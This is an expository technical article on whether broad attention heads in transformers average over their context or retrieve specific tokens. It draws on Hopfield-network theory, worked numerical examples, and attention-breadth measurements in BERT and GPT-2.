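# Attention heads that average over their context, and how to tell averaging from retrieval

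## How an attention head combines tokens

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer splits text into small pieces, called tokens, and processes them in parallel. Its attention heads carry information between tokens by taking weighted averages. A head works much like a lookup when nearly all the weight is on one token, but when the weight is spread over hundreds, the output can be close to a plain average over all the tokens the head can attend to.

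Researchers have reported broad heads mostly in the lower layers of transformers, which are closest to the input text. An early report, *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020), treated attention as a form of associative memory and concluded that heads in the first layers mostly average over their whole context. On that view, a broad head pools its context rather than retrieving a specific memory.

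### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector independently of the others.

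The heads and the MLP layer add their outputs to the vector they start from rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer below. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Whatever a head adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a summary from layer 1 can still affect layer 20. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

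### From queries and keys to a weighted sum

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formula that goes with it. Take one token as the current one. The head multiplies that token's residual-stream vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q$. It multiplies the vector of every token $i$ within its reach by two more learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between query and key sets how much a token counts, and the value is the content that the head passes on:

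$$a = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the query and the keys. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their sum. This gives the attention weights $a_i$, which are non-negative and sum to one. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so equal scores give equal weights however high or low they are. A token whose scaled score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

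Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the weights from concentrating on a few tokens just because $d$ is large. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With $d = 64$, a typical unscaled score would be about 8 in magnitude, and a gap of 8 between two tokens' scores gives one token nearly 3,000 times the weight of the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings the typical magnitude back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients, which leave the model little signal to learn from during training.

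Another learned matrix, the output matrix $W_O$, maps $o$ to a vector the size of the residual stream, and the model adds that vector to the stream. Because this map is linear, $W_O\,o = \sum_i a_i W_O v_i$, so an average of the values $v_i$ becomes the same average of the vectors $W_O v_i$.

Elhage and colleagues stress that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens a head attends to, separately from $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what information it moves from those tokens. In their thought experiment, one runs a model once to record its attention weights, then runs it again with those weights frozen. The substitution test relies on the same separation. An experimenter replaces a head's learned attention weights with fixed ones, such as equal weights, and measures how much worse the model performs.

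The attention formula does not depend on word order, so a model also needs position information. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Many newer models use the rotary method, which adjusts only the queries and keys. With position information, a head can favour nearby tokens regardless of their content. An equal average in the first layer barely changes when the tokens are shuffled, so it discards nearly all of the position information.

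Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging reduces the effective resolution of attention, and they used several heads per layer (eight in their model) to counteract this.

### Four tokens, three sets of weights

Suppose a head can read four tokens, and suppose its values have just two dimensions. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Value | Equal weights | One dominant weight | Two equal halves |
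|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (4, 0) | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| river | (0, 4) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| bank | (2, 0) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| flooded | (−2, 4) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Output | | (1, 2) | (3.88, 0.08) | (1, 2) |

Equal weights give the value mean, (1, 2), which is the unweighted average of the four value vectors. It matches none of the four tokens' vectors, and nobody could tell from it alone which tokens went in.

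With a weight of 0.97 on "The" and 0.01 on each of the others, the output is (3.88, 0.08), very nearly the value of "The". For these weights, the scaled score of "The" has to exceed each of the others by the natural logarithm of 97, about 4.6. In a head with 64-dimensional keys, that is a gap of about 37 in the raw dot product. Both cases use the same formula and values and differ only in their scores.

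An output equal to the mean of the value vectors does not prove that the head's weights are broad. In the last column, half the weight is on "The" and half is on "flooded", which also gives (1, 2), although the other two tokens get none. (A softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can get arbitrarily close.)

### Which tokens the mean covers

The value mean depends on which tokens a head can attend to, and this differs between models. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a bidirectional model. During training they hid 15% of the tokens and had the model predict them from the words on either side. Every head in BERT can attend to the whole input, so the value mean covers the same tokens at every position. The smaller of their two main models has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

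GPT-2, Llama and Mistral predict each token from the tokens before it, so their attention heads exclude all later tokens. This is equivalent to setting the scores of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The value mean then covers only the tokens up to and including the current one, and it changes as the text goes on. In the example, it is (4, 0) at "The", (2, 2) at "river", (2, 1.33) at "bank" and (1, 2) at "flooded".

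At the first token, a left-to-right head can read only one value, so its output equals the value mean regardless of its weights. This effect fades over the next positions. Suppose a head always retrieves exactly one token, and the values are equally long and mutually perpendicular. When the head can read $N$ tokens, the cosine similarity between its output and the value mean (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 1 at the first position, 0.71 at the second, 0.5 at the fourth and about 0.03 at the thousandth. A pure retriever therefore looks like an averager at the start of a text, so a study that includes the first few positions or uses very short texts will overstate how much heads average.

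Some left-to-right models narrow the range further. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with sliding-window attention, in which a head reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. In the model that *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, three of every four layers have a window of 1,024 tokens. For heads in such layers, the value mean can only be a mean over the window. A head with access to the full context may also give most of its weight to recent tokens, with weights that depend mainly on distance. A comparison with the mean of the whole context would miss this windowed averaging.

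### Loss, perplexity and ablation

Researchers judge whether a head matters by looking at the model's predictions. The usual loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ablation means removing or replacing a component and measuring how the loss changes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists the common versions: setting the component's output to zero, or replacing it with the component's output on a different input, its average output over many inputs, or its output on an input with added noise.

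Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many different texts, is easy to confuse with replacing the output with the value mean. Mean ablation removes the information specific to the current text, while the value mean keeps some of it because it averages over that text's tokens. Replacing a head's output with its value mean might therefore do no damage to the model even if mean-ablating the same head does a lot.

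Ablation can make a component look more or less important than it is. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing activations with zeros or noise can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use, which exaggerates the damage. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes the damage look smaller. Ferrando and colleagues also cite findings that a model can lose a significant fraction of its heads without performing worse, so it is not unusual to find a head that doesn't matter.

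### Memories in the context and facts in the weights

"Memory" has two meanings in this literature. For Ramsauer and colleagues, memories are stored patterns, which in a transformer correspond to the keys of the tokens in the context, so they change with the text. Vaswani and colleagues used the word similarly, for the source-sentence vectors that their model's decoder reads.

The other meaning concerns what a model learned in training. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation by Geva and colleagues (2021) of an MLP layer as a key-value memory, in which some learned weights detect patterns in the input and others hold the content to add when a pattern appears. These memories are the same for every text.

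A single head can use both information from the context and knowledge learned in training. Elhage and colleagues found that in a small model with one attention layer, an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after the fragment "K", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. "Israel" comes from the context, while the link to "Knesset" is in the learned matrices. The claim that a broad head does not retrieve a specific memory applies only to the context, so a head that averages perfectly may still have plenty of training knowledge in $W_V$ and $W_O$.

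### The claim in six parts

The question is whether a broad head in a trained model pools its context without retrieving a specific memory. In specific retrieval, a head selects one or a few tokens because their keys match the query, and passes on their content. An averaging head is one whose output on ordinary text stays close to the mean of the values over the whole context or a stated window. Pooling also requires that later parts of the model use that average. The full claim has six parts, and a head can satisfy only some of them.

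1. Breadth. Many tokens share the head's attention weight.

2. Closeness to the mean. The output lies near the value mean. Breadth doesn't guarantee this: a head that gives every noun twice the weight of every other word is very broad, yet its output leans towards the nouns in every text.

3. Independence from the input. The weights hardly change when the words change. This is separate from breadth as well. Elhage and colleagues show a head that gives its weight to the current or the previous token, largely on the basis of position, and such a head is about as narrow as a head can be.

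4. Not being idle. The head's output makes a difference to the loss. Some heads place their weight on a default token with a small value vector when nothing matches the query, and then add almost nothing to the residual stream.

5. Use by later components. An MLP layer or a later head responds to what the pooled vector reveals about this particular text. Suppose the value mean came out nearly the same for every text. Removing the head could still raise the loss, but only because later layers had come to rely on a constant.

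6. Absence of retrieval. The head does not switch to selecting specific tokens on rare inputs. The induction head shows how a switch can work. It searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and passes on the token that came next, so that, in an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a second "Aunt" leads back to the "Sally" that followed the first. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, these heads rest on the first token and do nothing when they find no match. A broad head could in principle have a similar trigger, and if the trigger is rare enough, averages over ordinary text will hide it.

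## Averaging and retrieval as two outcomes of the same formula

The idea that a broad head pools its context without retrieving anything comes from a theory of memory. Ramsauer and colleagues derived the attention formula from a Hopfield network, a model that stores vectors and recovers the one most similar to a cue. In their version, the same rule can return one stored vector or an average of all of them, depending on how far apart the vectors are and on a scaling constant.

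### Stored patterns and an energy function

John Hopfield described the original network in 1982. It stores patterns, such as black-and-white images written as lists of +1 and −1. To restore a damaged image, the network applies an update rule repeatedly until its state stops changing, ideally at the original image. It can store about 0.14 patterns per list entry with few errors, but it confuses patterns that resemble each other. A blog post by ml-jku, the machine-learning group in Linz behind the Hopfield paper, gives an example. A network for 64 × 64 pixel images should hold roughly 570 patterns, but retrieval already fails with six cartoon images because they are correlated.

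Krotov and Hopfield (2016) and Demircigil and colleagues (2017) changed the network so that small differences in similarity count for more, which greatly increased the number of patterns it could store. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the 2017 paper's exponential version from binary patterns to real-valued vectors, so that it could serve as a layer in a trained network.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the stored patterns and $\xi$ the current state. The network assigns every state an energy:

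$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi} + \frac{1}{2}\|\xi\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The first term is low when the state aligns with a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The constant $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature. If all patterns have the same length, the energy is (up to a constant) $-1/\beta$ times the logarithm of a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each pattern, with width $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. The bumps are wide and merge into a single valley in the energy when $\beta$ is small, while each pattern has its own valley when $\beta$ is large.

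The update rule moves the state downhill:

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi) = \sum_i a_i x_i$$

Here $X$ is the matrix with the patterns as its columns, and the $a_i$ are the softmax weights. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that an update never raises the energy and that, with repeated updates, the energy approaches its value at a stationary point, which is either a minimum or a saddle point. The essay *An Energy-Based Perspective on Attention Mechanisms in Transformers* gives a quicker way to derive the update rule. The gradient of the energy is $\xi - X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^T\xi)$, so a gradient-descent step of size one cancels $\xi$ and leaves the weighted average.

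To derive attention, we treat the keys as the stored patterns and the query as the state, and set $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$. One update then gives $\sum_i a_i k_i$, an average of the keys with the same weights an attention head would use. Multiplying this by a matrix $W_V$ turns it into an average of values. In this derivation the values are computed from the keys, while a transformer computes them directly from the residual stream. Ramsauer and colleagues switch to the transformer's version in passing, but the difference affects what the theory implies about a head's output.

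### The global average, the metastable state and the single pattern

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- a global average, close to the mean of all the patterns, when no pattern stands apart from the others;
- a metastable state, close to the mean of a group of patterns that resemble each other and differ from the rest;
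- a point close to one stored pattern, when that pattern is well separated from all the others.

They define the separation of pattern $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = x_i\cdot x_i - \max_{j\neq i} x_i\cdot x_j$$

For patterns of equal length, this is half the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. Let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern. If the query and the fixed point $x_i^*$ both lie within $1/(2\beta M)$ of $x_i$, then

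$$\|x_i - x_i^*\| \le 2e\,(N-1)\,M\,e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$$

The bound on the retrieval error therefore falls exponentially in $\beta\Delta_i$. It grows only linearly with the number of patterns, so $\beta\Delta_i$ must increase by about 2.3 to keep the bound the same when going from 100 patterns to 1,000.

What guarantees that there is only one fixed point, the global average? The main text refers readers to Lemma A7 in the appendix, but that lemma deals with the opposite case, a fixed point near a single pattern. The condition is in Lemma A3:

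$$\beta\, m_{\max}^2 < 1$$

where $m_{\max}$ is the largest distance from any pattern to the mean of all patterns. To see why this works, move the state slightly and ask how much the output moves. The answer is $\beta$ times the covariance matrix of the patterns, with each pattern counted according to its softmax weight. The variance in any direction is at most $m_{\max}^2$. If $\beta m_{\max}^2$ is below 1, an update therefore brings any two states closer together, and repeated updates lead to the same point from every start.

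If the patterns average to zero, that point is exactly their mean. Otherwise it can lie some distance from the mean, because the mean aligns better with some patterns than with others. Metastable states arise in the same way within a group of patterns. The group has to be tight ($\beta m_{\max}^2 \le 1$, measured from the group's own centre), and its centre has to be well separated from the patterns outside it.

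For a fixed point near a single pattern, Lemma A7 requires

$$\Delta_i \ge \frac{2}{\beta N} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(2(N-1)N\beta M^2\right)$$

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and many sets of keys meet neither, so the lemmas don't settle whether those keys lead to averaging or retrieval. One example is a set of 500 keys, each with 64 independent components of mean 0 and variance 1, the kind of vector used to justify dividing by $\sqrt{d}$. A typical key lies about 8 from the mean, and $\beta$ is 1/8, so $\beta m_{\max}^2$ is at least about 8 and Lemma A3 does not apply. Lemma A7 requires a separation of more than 120, but the squared length of a typical key is only 64.

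### Three patterns in the plane

A small example makes the difference between one update and many visible. Take three patterns of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Their mean is zero, $m_{\max}$ is 1, and each has a separation of 1.5. Let the query equal the first pattern. Its dot products with the three patterns are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the first pattern gets a weight of

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1+2e^{-1.5\beta}}$$

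The other two patterns sum to the negative of the first, so the output is always a multiple of the first pattern. The table gives that multiple. In the last two rows, the query has a different length but the same direction.

| β | Length of query | Weight on first pattern | Output after one update | Limit of repeated updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | the mean (0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 | the mean (0) |
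| 10 | 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost the first pattern |
| 1 | 10 | almost 1 | almost 1 | the mean (0) |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.05 | almost the first pattern |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the weights are nearly equal and the output is close to the mean. At $\beta = 10$ the output matches the first pattern to within about one part in a million, which is below the error bound of 3.3 parts in a million. ml-jku reports the same contrast with grey-scale images, where the update returns one image at $\beta = 8$ and several superimposed images at $\beta = 0.5$.

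In the middle case, $\beta = 1$, one update gives 0.54 times the first pattern. Feeding the output back in as the next query gives 0.29, then 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, and the sequence shrinks towards zero. Repeated updates therefore converge to the global average, although the first output is more than halfway to a stored pattern. The error bound is uninformative here because it is 2.4, which is more than the length of the patterns.

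Solving for the fixed points directly shows that the mean is the only one up to $\beta \approx 1.83$. Just above that, a stable point appears between the mean and each pattern, and the mean stays stable until $\beta = 2$. Lemma A3 covers the example only below $\beta = 1$, and Lemma A7 guarantees a fixed point near each pattern only from about $\beta = 2.8$.

Other researchers have studied this change as a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour like water freezing. *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2023) studies $N$ symmetrically arranged patterns. Equal weights are a fixed point at every $\beta$, but this point loses its stability at a critical $\beta$ that depends on $N$. At high $\beta$, the energy minima lie close to the stored patterns. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) studies three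 less symmetrical patterns in the plane. There is a single attractor as $\beta$ approaches zero. As $\beta$ rises, memories form through two saddle-node bifurcations, each of which creates a stable point and an unstable point together.

These transitions occur in the limit of repeated updates, but the output of a single update changes gradually with $\beta$. In the three-pattern example, starting from the first pattern, the limit jumps from 0 at $\beta = 1.8$ to 0.72 at $\beta = 2$, while the output of a single update rises only from 0.82 to 0.86. An attention head makes a single update, so averaging and retrieval are two ends of a continuous range of outputs, and the three kinds of fixed point don't correspond to three separate kinds of output.

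### What one update leaves of the argument

A transformer layer applies each of its heads once, so each head makes only one update. For retrieval, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update lands very close to the fixed point if the pattern is well separated from the others and the query starts near it.

A similar guarantee for averaging follows from Lemma A3. One update leaves at most a fraction $\beta m_{\max}^2$ of the distance between the query and the global fixed point. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the example, the bound is 10% and the actual fraction is 5%. So "global averaging" is a fair description of a single update when $\beta m_{\max}^2$ is far below 1. When it is close to 1, as in the second row of the table, the output of a single update can be far from the mean even if repeated updates would converge there.

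The same gap affects how one reads measurements. Ramsauer and colleagues inferred the kind of fixed point in BERT from the weights of a single update, by counting how many tokens it takes to reach 90% of the total weight. At $\beta = 1$, the example needs all three patterns to reach 90%, which puts it in their broadest class. Yet the output is 0.54 times one pattern, while the mean of the patterns is zero. Three patterns are an extreme case, but the count doesn't rule out a similar mismatch with more.

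Later layers in an ordinary transformer do not supply the missing updates, because those updates would have to use the same keys and matrices, and each layer has its own. Each layer also adds its output to the residual stream, whereas the Hopfield rule replaces the old state. The next layer's input is therefore a mixture of the original vector, the head's output, and the outputs of the other heads and the MLP.

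### Why it can be best to land in between

An output of 0.54 times a pattern, which looks like a failed retrieval or an unfinished average in the Hopfield picture, is the right answer for some tasks. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) describes one. A layer receives a set of clean vectors, all drawn from one distribution, and one more vector from the same distribution with Gaussian noise added. The layer has to recover the clean version of the noisy vector. The distribution changes from prompt to prompt, so the layer must learn about it from the context.

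The guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the possible clean vectors, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy vector. For clean vectors on a sphere around the origin, Smart and colleagues prove that one step of softmax attention converges to this best guess as the context grows, if $\beta$ is one divided by the variance of the noise. More noise therefore requires a lower $\beta$, which gives a broader average. In the three-pattern example, suppose the patterns are equally likely and the noise has variance 1. If the noisy vector equals the first pattern, the best guess is 0.54 times that pattern. Returning the full pattern would ignore the chance that the clean vector was one of the other two, while returning the mean of the three would ignore the noisy vector.

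They also trained one-layer networks from random starting weights, on 16-dimensional vectors with 500 clean examples in each context. In all three tasks (flat subspaces, spheres and clusters), the learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and the error was close to the best achievable. On the clusters, $\beta$ settled at about 5.1, while the theoretical formula gives 10. That formula assumes clusters of zero width, and the clusters in the experiment had some width.

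Repeating the step can make the result worse. In a test on a circle of radius 1 with noise variance 10, repeated updates moved the estimate to a point that did not depend on the noisy query, which is the only information about which vector to recover. This follows from Lemma A3. Here $\beta$ is 0.1 and no point on the circle can be more than 2 from the mean of the context, so $\beta m_{\max}^2$ is at most 0.4, which is small enough that the updates converge to the same point from every query.

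This proof covers chosen tasks and doesn't show that heads in language models remove noise. The setting also keeps queries, keys and values in one shared space, as the Hopfield derivation does. Smart and colleagues cite Trockman and Kolter (2023), who noted that heads in trained transformers sometimes have matrices resembling multiples of the identity. The setting is less artificial for those heads. Smart and colleagues leave open whether several layers can act as several steps on harder tasks.

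Another of their results applies to broad heads more directly. When the scores are small, softmax attention is approximately the mean plus a correction that is linear in the query. In the notation of an attention head reading $N$ tokens:

$$o \approx \bar v + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\,\frac{q\cdot(k_i - \bar k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\bar v$ and $\bar k$ are the means of the values and the keys. For the three patterns, this predicts an output of 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is correct to two decimals, and 0.5 at $\beta = 1$, where the true figure is 0.54.

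The value mean is the same for every query, so any part of the output that depends on the query has to come from the correction. Even a small correction can matter. In the subspace task, the clean vectors average to about zero, so the correction was the useful part of the output. Training brought $\beta$ to 0.19, about a third of what it was in a version without softmax, and enlarged the values by a similar factor to compensate. The scores in the softmax network were still not tiny. Under the settings Smart and colleagues report, their standard deviation would be about 1.3, so the weights were far from equal and the approximation is only a rough guide to what the network computed.

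### Separate matrices for values and queries

We can infer little about a head's output from the average of keys in the Hopfield derivation, because a transformer does not compute its values from its keys. Two tokens can have almost the same key but very different values, or vice versa. Only the weights are sure to be the same in the average of keys and the average of values.

The four-token example showed that a head's output can equal the mean of its values without broad weights. A slight preference for one token can also pull the output well away from that mean if the token's value vector is very long. A theorem about keys alone therefore cannot establish that the output is close to the mean. That requires measuring the output itself or showing that the weights are close enough to equal for the values in question.

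The retrieval theorems assume that the query starts close to a stored pattern. But in a transformer, a query need not resemble any key, because queries and keys come from different matrices. The query may be much longer than all the keys or point in a different direction.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of query length. With $\beta = 1$ and a query ten times as long, one update returns the first pattern almost perfectly, even though the mean is the only fixed point. With $\beta = 10$ and a query of length 0.01, one update returns nearly the mean, even though the patterns are separated well enough to be retrieved. For a single update, multiplying the query's length by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. The factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ is therefore only part of a head's real inverse temperature, and the rest comes from the learned query and key matrices.

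The Hopfield account could put two heads in different classes even if their attention weights are identical on every text. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query equally, so the softmax weights don't change. But it alters the separations $\Delta_i$ and can move the fixed points.

Weights can be nearly equal because the keys are almost identical, because the query is short, or because the query is perpendicular to the differences between the keys. Ramsauer and colleagues explain averaging by the first cause, a lack of separation between stored patterns. The cause affects how a head responds to rare inputs. If a head's keys are nearly identical on every text, it can select a token only with an exceptionally long query. A head with well-separated keys whose queries are merely short on ordinary text could switch to retrieval when a single unusual token produces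 a longer query.

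## Broad attention in the lower layers of BERT and GPT-2

Under the Hopfield account, a head can either average or retrieve, so finding out which a trained head does requires measurement. In 2019 and 2020, several groups measured how widely the heads of BERT and GPT-2 spread their attention weights. They found many broad heads in the lowest layers, along with some very narrow ones. Even a broad head's weights can be far from equal, though.

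### Entropy and k90

These studies measure breadth in two ways. One is the entropy of the attention weights at a given token:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when $N$ tokens have equal weights. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Raising $e$ to the entropy converts it into a number of tokens, so a head with an entropy of 3 nats is as spread out as one that divides its weight equally among about 20 tokens.

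The other measure, k90, is the smallest number of tokens whose attention weights add up to at least 0.90. BERT reads at most 512 tokens. If all 512 have equal weights, k90 is 461, because 460 tokens hold only 89.8% of the weight.

The effective number of tokens, $1/\sum_i a_i^2$, is a useful check on both. It is also 512 for equal weights, but it drops quickly when a single token has a large weight. The table compares the three measures for some invented sets of weights over 512 tokens.

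| Weights | Entropy (nats) | k90 | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 512 tokens | 6.24 | 461 | 512 |
| 90% shared by 257 tokens, 10% by the other 255 | 5.87 | 257 | 313 |
| 50% on one token, the rest shared equally | 3.81 | 410 | 4 |
| 10% on each of ten tokens | 2.30 | 9 | 10 |

In the third row, one token has half the weight, but k90 is still close to what it would be with equal weights, because it takes 409 of the other tokens to bring the total from 0.5 to 0.90. A high k90 therefore doesn't rule out a single dominant token. The output of such a head is halfway between that token's value vector and the mean of all the others.

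### Broad and narrow heads side by side in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens each, and computed each head's average entropy. Some heads attended very broadly, especially in the lower layers, with particularly high entropies in the first layer. These heads typically gave no word more than 10% of their weight. Clark and colleagues described their output as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence, meaning a sum that mixes the words' vectors without weighting any of them heavily.

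A ceiling of 10% is loose. An equal share of 128 tokens is about 0.8%, so one token could receive almost 13 times that and stay below the ceiling. A head that attends to only ten tokens, as in the last row of the table, could also meet it. The high entropies are better evidence of breadth, but they are averages over many tokens and don't show how close the output came to the value mean.

Other heads in the same layers were narrow. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, gave more than half their weight on average to the next token. Four more, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half to the previous token. Five of these nine heads are in the first three layers, where broad heads are also most common, so being in a low layer is weak evidence that a particular head averages.

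Broad attention also occurs in BERT's last layer. There, attention from the start token, which BERT adds to every input, had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an equal spread over about 49 tokens. One of BERT's two training tasks uses this token's final vector to judge whether the second half of the input followed the first in the source text. Clark and colleagues attribute the broad attention to this task, which requires a representation of the whole input. No one has a similar training-based explanation for a typical broad head in layer 1.

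### Heads that rest on the separator token

BERT also places a separator token after each of the two texts in its input. Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these separators. With equal weights, the two separators in a 128-token input would get 1/64 of the attention.

One explanation the paper considers is that the separator collects information about the whole segment, which other heads then read from it. If so, heads should attend broadly when the separator is the current token. Instead, they gave more than 90% of their weight to the two separators.

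Clark and colleagues concluded that attention to the separator is probably a way for a head to do nothing. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, but when the current token isn't a noun, it mostly attends to the separator. They also computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to the separators were very small. Because these gradients only measure the effect of small changes, they don't show that removing all of this attention would be harmless.

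If an idle head of this kind gives all its weight to the two separators, its k90 is at most 2, the same as for a head that retrieves two informative words. The k90 value alone is therefore not enough to identify a head as retrieving or averaging.

### GPT-2 and the first token

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measured attention in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The data were 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with an average length of about 28 tokens. Many heads in the two lowest layers had high entropy. One head in the lowest layer spread its weight roughly evenly over all previous tokens, while another in that layer attended mainly to the current token.

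In GPT-2, the first token plays a role similar to BERT's separators. On average it received 57% of the attention, and some heads gave it over 97%. Vig and Belinkov regarded attention to the first token as the default when a head finds nothing relevant, so they excluded that token and rescaled the remaining weights before computing entropies. A head with 80% of its weight on the first token can therefore have a high entropy in their results if it spreads the other 20% evenly. This is a minor problem in the lowest layers, whose heads give the first token little weight.

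They also tested whether the attention weights depend on the text. For each head and each pair of positions, they measured how far the weight in individual sentences deviated from its average over all sentences, and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. Many heads in the first layers scored low, which suggests that their weights depended more on position than on content. The lowest score they mention, 0.004, is for a narrow head that attends to the previous token. The measure covers only the first ten tokens of each sentence, so it cannot show whether a head reacts to a rare word far back in a long text.

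In the lowest layers, the share of attention that comes *from* each part of speech roughly matches how common it is in the text. This is because the attention weights at every token sum to one, so if a fifth of the tokens are nouns, a fifth of the attention comes from nouns, whatever words it goes to. As Vig and Belinkov explain, leaving out the first token hardly changes this in layers that give it little weight. The match would hold equally for a head that always retrieved a single word, so it is not evidence that early heads treat all words alike.

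Attention *to* each part of speech is more informative and is uneven. The five heads that give the largest share of their attention to determiners, such as "the" and "a", are all in the first four layers. If some of these heads also attend broadly, their outputs could be weighted towards determiners in every text.

A head can also reach far back without being broad. The head with the longest average reach, 14.2 positions, was in layer 5, but its attention entropy was only 0.41 nats, equivalent to attending evenly to about one and a half tokens. It concentrated on words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart.

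### Four classes of heads

Ramsauer and colleagues used k90 to sort BERT's heads by the number of tokens they average over. For every head in several pre-trained models, they computed k90 at each token of many texts and took the median. For an input of $N$ tokens, the class boundaries are $N/2$, $N/8$ and $N/32$. The table shows these boundaries for 512 tokens and the layers where they found each class to be common in bert-base-cased, a version of BERT that distinguishes upper and lower case.

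| Class | Median k90 | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| I | above 256 | layer 1, and many heads in other low layers |
| II | above 64, up to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | above 16, up to 64 | layers 10 to 12 |
| IV | 16 or less | layers 6 to 8 |

The narrowest heads are in the middle layers, and the last layers are broader again. Some of the narrow heads may be idle, since layers 6 to 8 fall within the range where Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention goes to separators.

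Class I is for averaging over a very large number of tokens, but it begins at half the context. The second row of the earlier table has a k90 of 257, so it would count as class I, even though each token in one half of the context gets nine times as much weight as each token in the other half. The third row also belongs to class I, even though a single token gets half the weight.

The boundaries can also exclude a head that does average. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) added up BERT's attention by relative position over 1,800 short texts in *Telling BERT's Full Story*. In the first layers, most heads gave more weight to earlier tokens than to later ones, and three heads in layer 2 gave almost none to later tokens. A head that weighted all tokens up to the current one equally, and later tokens not at all, would have a k90 of 231 halfway through a 512-token text. Its median k90 over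 the whole text would be about the same, which would put it in class II even though it computes an exact mean of the tokens so far.

Rare behaviour also can't be detected from a median. If a head has equal weights at 51% of tokens and retrieves a single token at the other 49%, its median k90 is still 461. Ramsauer and colleagues also plotted the full distribution for each head. A pattern that common would be visible there, but a switch to retrieval at one token in a thousand would be hard to see. Average entropy is just as insensitive to rare behaviour. In a text of 128 tokens, equal weights have an entropy of 4.85 nats, and dropping to zero at one token in a thousand would lower the average by less than 0.005 nats.

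Another difficulty is that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output in long texts. Pascual and colleagues cite a finding by Brunner and colleagues (2020) that this can happen when a text has more tokens than the head's output has dimensions. BERT-base heads have 64 dimensions, so Pascual and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens. The other two BERT studies used longer texts.

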